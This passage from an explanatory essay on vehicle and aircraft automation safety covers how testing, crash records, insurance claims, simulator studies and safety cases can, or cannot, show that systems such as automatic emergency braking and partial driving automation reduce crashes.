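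Designers can reduce this risk by making the intervention familiar and announcing it. Auto GCAS tells the pilot when a recovery starts and ends, and test pilots liked that it flew the manoeuvre they would have flown themselves. In December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado and its Garmin Autoland system engaged by itself (AIN, 2026). The pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but they left the system on and it landed the aircraft. One landing is weak evidence, however, and all of these people were trained pilots. Drivers get no training in what emergency braking feels like, and a driver who presses the accelerator in alarm may cancel it.

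People may also take more risks because they expect the filter to save them, as the Munich taxi drivers did with anti-lock brakes. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a US safety committee's warning that overreliance on autopilots and fading manual skills contribute to fatal collisions with terrain. An autopilot encourages both problems more than a filter does, because it flies the aircraft for hours while the pilot watches. With a filter, the pilot still flies and keeps practising.

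Cicchino and PARTS counted crashes by ordinary drivers of cars with automatic braking, so their results include the effect of any extra carelessness, and front-to-rear crashes still fell by about half. Their figures don't rule out that some drivers became less careful, or that they will as the systems improve. Pilots have little reason to rely on Auto GCAS, because it doesn't act until an alert pilot would already be uncomfortable, and then it pulls 5 g and records the event. A car could likewise brake so late and so firmly that nobody would want to rely on it for routine stops, but it would then hit some obstacles that earlier braking would have avoided.

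## What testing and accident records can establish

The evidence for automatic emergency braking comes from counting crashes, which required no model of the driver. Using the same method, without a proof, to establish that any human-cyber-physical system rarely goes wrong would require a very long record of ordinary people using it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest p compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

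(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). The earlier figure of about 300 surgeons comes from the same rule, since no misses among 300 puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 1%.

For road deaths, each mile can count as a trial. The United States had 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026). At a rounded rate of 1.2, a manufacturer needs 3/(1.2/100 million) = 250 million miles without a death to show that its system is no worse than average. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 11 years. Any death along the way raises the requirement:

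| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |
| 5 | 876 million |

The number of miles required also rises as ordinary driving gets safer. NHTSA estimates a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which would require 273 million miles. A system that works only on motorways should be compared with other motorway driving, where deaths per mile are below the national average, so it would need even more miles.

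Showing that a system is better than average takes even longer. A system whose true death rate was 20% below the average of 1.2 per 100 million miles would have to drive about 5.6 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating any improvement. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* cites a similar prediction, that autonomous cars would need "billions of miles" of testing, as a reason to use simulation and proof as well.

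Aviation sets a much stricter target. A manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show by testing alone that such failures happen less than once in a billion hours. That is more than 100 times the 28 million hours that the A330 and A340 had flown by the time of the report on the Qantas accident. Testing can't replace analysis at that level, though it could for driver assistance, mostly after millions of people have bought the system.

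### When the software or its users change

The rule assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure, which may not hold after a software update. If one version drives 250 million miles without a death and its replacement has driven 10 million, also without a death, the new version's record only supports an upper limit of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, 25 times the national average. The manufacturer can count the earlier miles only if it can argue, from analysis or new tests, that the update didn't affect the risk.

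An update can also change the driver's behaviour without changing the driving software. In 2024, for example, Tesla decided to silence its warning of poor camera visibility. Miles driven with the audible warning are weak evidence of how drivers respond to the silenced one.

People's behavior also changes without any update to the system. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, warn that someone who moves to a different car may keep delegating tasks that the new car can't do. Other road users may learn to push in front of cautious automated cars.

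Bloomfield and colleagues point out that in test programmes with professional safety drivers, engineers fix the faults the drivers notice, so the remaining faults tend to be those that people find hard to notice. The drivers also become less vigilant as they intervene less often. A fall in interventions may therefore mean that the automation is improving, that the drivers are missing more of its faults, or both.

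### Crash rates with and without partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have looked for a benefit from partial automation in cars already on the road. In an encouraging early result, HLDI (2019) reported that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist "is preventing crashes", but called for more research into how.

Later studies did not support this. HLDI compared insurance claims for 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues with different equipment (IIHS, 2024). Claims for damage to other vehicles were 8% lower for cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist reduced them further. Among 2013–2017 BMWs and Minis, the reduction was 13% for cars with warning and braking and 25% for those that also had adaptive cruise control. BMW's partial automation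 brought no statistically significant further reduction.

The claims data did not record the type of road or whether the automation was on when a crash happened. Many minor, low-speed crashes in town could have hidden a benefit on motorways. Jessica Cicchino therefore used police reports from 17 states in *Convenience or safety system* (2024) and analysed motorways and slower roads separately.

| Equipment on the Nissan Rogue | Front-to-rear crash rate compared with cars without crash-avoidance features |
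|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic braking | 49% lower |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | 54% lower |
| The same, with ProPILOT Assist | 62% lower |

The last two rows imply that cars with ProPILOT Assist had about 17% fewer of these crashes than cars with everything except lane centring. But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Since a system can't prevent crashes while it is off, something else about these cars or their owners probably explains the difference.

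Headlights may be part of the explanation. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better headlights, and the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. For the BMWs, Cicchino could study only crashes in which a car left its lane, because cars with partial automation also had a more advanced system for preventing front-to-rear crashes. She found no significant effect of partial automation on the lane-departure crashes.

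IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats", which implies that it has no safety benefit. The studies support the slightly weaker conclusion that nobody has shown one. Suppose drivers use the system for 10% of their miles, those miles are as risky as the rest, and the system prevents 30% of the crashes that would otherwise happen in them. Their overall crash rate would fall by only 3%. Better headlights could easily hide a change that small, whether it was a decrease or an increase. The cars studied are also old, so newer systems may do better or worse.

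### Why manufacturers' figures look better

Tesla publishes much more favourable figures. For the second quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.69 million miles with its Autopilot technology in use and one per 963,000 miles without it. It gave a US average of one per 702,000 miles.

The insurance researchers compared cars with and without the equipment, whether or not drivers were using it, which dilutes any effect. Tesla compares miles driven with the system on and off, but drivers mostly choose to use it on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway.

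This choice alone can produce a large difference. Suppose that cars crash once per 4 million miles on motorways and once per million miles elsewhere, and that automation has no effect. If 95% of automated miles are on motorways but only 30% of manual miles are, drivers crash once per 3.5 million miles with the automation and once per 1.3 million without it. The automation appears to make driving 2.7 times as safe.

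Noah Goodall's *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023) adjusts Tesla's crash figures for road type and driver age. In the unadjusted figures, cars using Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile than cars using only active safety features. Adjusting for road type reduced the difference to 10%, and also adjusting for age turned it into an 11% increase. Goodall had to estimate road use from other studies, so the 11% figure is not good evidence that Autopilot causes crashes. The adjustments show how much of Autopilot's published advantage may come from differences in roads and drivers.

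The comparison with the US average also mixes two ways of counting crashes. Tesla counts those in which an airbag or other restraint deployed, while national statistics are based largely on police reports. NHTSA noted in 2024 that only about 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment. Two companies with equally safe cars could therefore publish very different crash rates.

### What US crash reports leave out

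Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes involving partial automation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) sets out the current rules. A manufacturer must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The report is due within five days of the manufacturer learning of the crash. NHTSA expects about 3,700 such reports a year.

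The order does not require companies to report the number of miles driven with the system on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports. In May 2026 NHTSA declined to add a mileage requirement. It regards the order as an early warning of possible defects, not a tool for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is a reasonable way to look for defects, but without mileage the public cannot check manufacturers' safety claims. The NTSB had asked NHTSA in 2017 to require mileage reports, and in 2026 it closed that recommendation as "unacceptable action".

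The crash counts are also incomplete, because a manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about. The NTSB found that Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports by December 2025, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers had each submitted fewer than ten. Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company, and 83% of its reports came from that data. Ford's data system did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio BlueCruise crash almost two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later from the NTSB. As with surgical robots, a company may have more reports because it is better at finding out what happened.

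Even when a crash is reported, the records may lack data that investigators need. US rules set standards for recording speed and braking before a crash, but they don't require a car to record whether partial automation was on or what alerts it gave. NHTSA planned to consider such a requirement but dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems. The NTSB wants cars with partial automation to record such data and to notify the manufacturer automatically after a reportable crash.

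### What simulator studies can show

A simulator lets researchers create dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur over millions of miles of driving. They can give every driver the same hazard, randomly assign drivers to two warning designs and measure which works better. Random assignment avoids the confounding that affects comparisons between car owners.

Participants in takeover experiments know they are being tested and expect something to happen. After one hazard they also expect another, which may be why repeat takeovers were faster in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis. Each person can therefore be truly surprised only once, and an average over several hazards makes drivers seem quicker than they would be on an uneventful commute.

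Short sessions also leave no time for habits to form, such as the Volvo drivers' growing distraction over a month. A normal-sized experiment will usually miss rare behaviour, as a usability test with 15 surgeons would. To show that no more than one driver in 10,000 fails to respond in time, researchers would need to surprise 30,000 participants once each and see no failures.

Designers can learn more from failures in a simulator than from successes. If alert volunteers miss a warning within an hour of being told about it, tired owners will probably miss it too. Simulator failures still need cautious interpretation, mainly because nobody can get hurt, so some participants may take less care than they would on a road. Field trials lasting months better reflect how people drive when they are tired, were briefed long ago and could get hurt, but they include few real emergencies.

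### Building a safety case

Engineers can combine proofs, tests and records of use in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They divide the main claim into smaller ones and support each with the most suitable evidence.

A proof can establish that the car approaching a stopped vehicle will stop if its sensors detect the vehicle at 150 m and the road allows braking at 6 m/s². Tests can establish how often the sensors detect vehicles at that distance. Monitoring after sale can check whether roads, software and drivers still match the assumptions.

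A safety claim can take far less testing if its parts are tested separately. Suppose a car meets a stopped vehicle once every 100,000 miles, its sensors miss one in 1,000 of these vehicles, and the driver fails to react to 40% of those they miss. The car then crashes once every 250 million miles. Testing that crash rate directly would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but 3,000 staged encounters without a miss are enough to support the sensors' claimed miss rate.

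The multiplication is valid only if drivers miss 40% of stopped vehicles when the sensors fail. If the sensors fail mainly on dark roads, where drivers miss 80% of stopped vehicles, the car crashes twice as often as calculated, even though each component passed its own test. Both BlueCruise crashes happened at night. Monitoring after sale is valuable partly because it can reveal conditions in which sensors and drivers tend to fail together.

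ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A related standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. Under ISO 21448, manufacturers look for conditions in which the design is inadequate, such as when a sensor can't distinguish a stopped car from a bridge. They work to reduce known hazardous situations, search for unknown ones, and monitor the system in use.

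ISO 21448 covers inadequate designs and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate alteration of the system. A manufacturer can't dismiss the risk of a driver looking at a phone just because the manual forbids it. The manufacturer has to consider how likely this is and what happens if the automation needs the driver's help at that moment. Because the standard covers more than defects, Ford's statement that BlueCruise had none would not settle whether the system met it.

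NHTSA says it uses crash reports partly to judge whether manufacturers have designed adequately for foreseeable misuse. ISO 21448 describes a process, but manufacturers have to justify their own limits for acceptable risk, so a manufacturer can follow the standard and still assume too much about drivers in its safety case.

### Saving lives without a guarantee

Assisted systems could save many lives even if nobody can guarantee that they are safe, so demanding a guarantee could lead to more deaths. About 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, so a system that prevented a tenth of these deaths would save more than 3,600 people a year. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled highly automated cars and found that introducing them when they were only slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

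Airline accident records seem to support this argument. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra report in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024) that passengers' risk of death worldwide fell by a factor of about 39, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Airliners became much more automated over those years, and the risk fell even though no one had proved how crews would behave.

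The decline in airline accidents can't show how much automation contributed to it. Engines, weather forecasts, crew training and air traffic control also improved, and investigators studied accidents in detail so that airlines and manufacturers could learn from them. Airliners also have two trained pilots, so we can learn little from their record about car drivers. A falling average also doesn't show that each new system is safe, since the period with the lowest risk includes both 737 MAX crashes.

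A system can still be worth having for its overall benefit, even without a guarantee that it is safe. Automatic emergency braking, the best example, roughly halves front-to-rear crashes. At the BlueCruise hearing, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy contrasted the proven benefit of automatic braking with hands-free systems, which she called mainly "convenience features", according to the radio station WDBO. The benefit of partial automation is still only assumed.

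Testing that assumption with better data would not take long. If a million owners each drove 2,500 miles a year with the system on, they would cover 250 million miles in about five weeks. Regulators would still need to know where and when people drove those miles, and how many people died in comparable driving without the system. Much of this driving is already happening, but NHTSA doesn't require manufacturers to report the miles.
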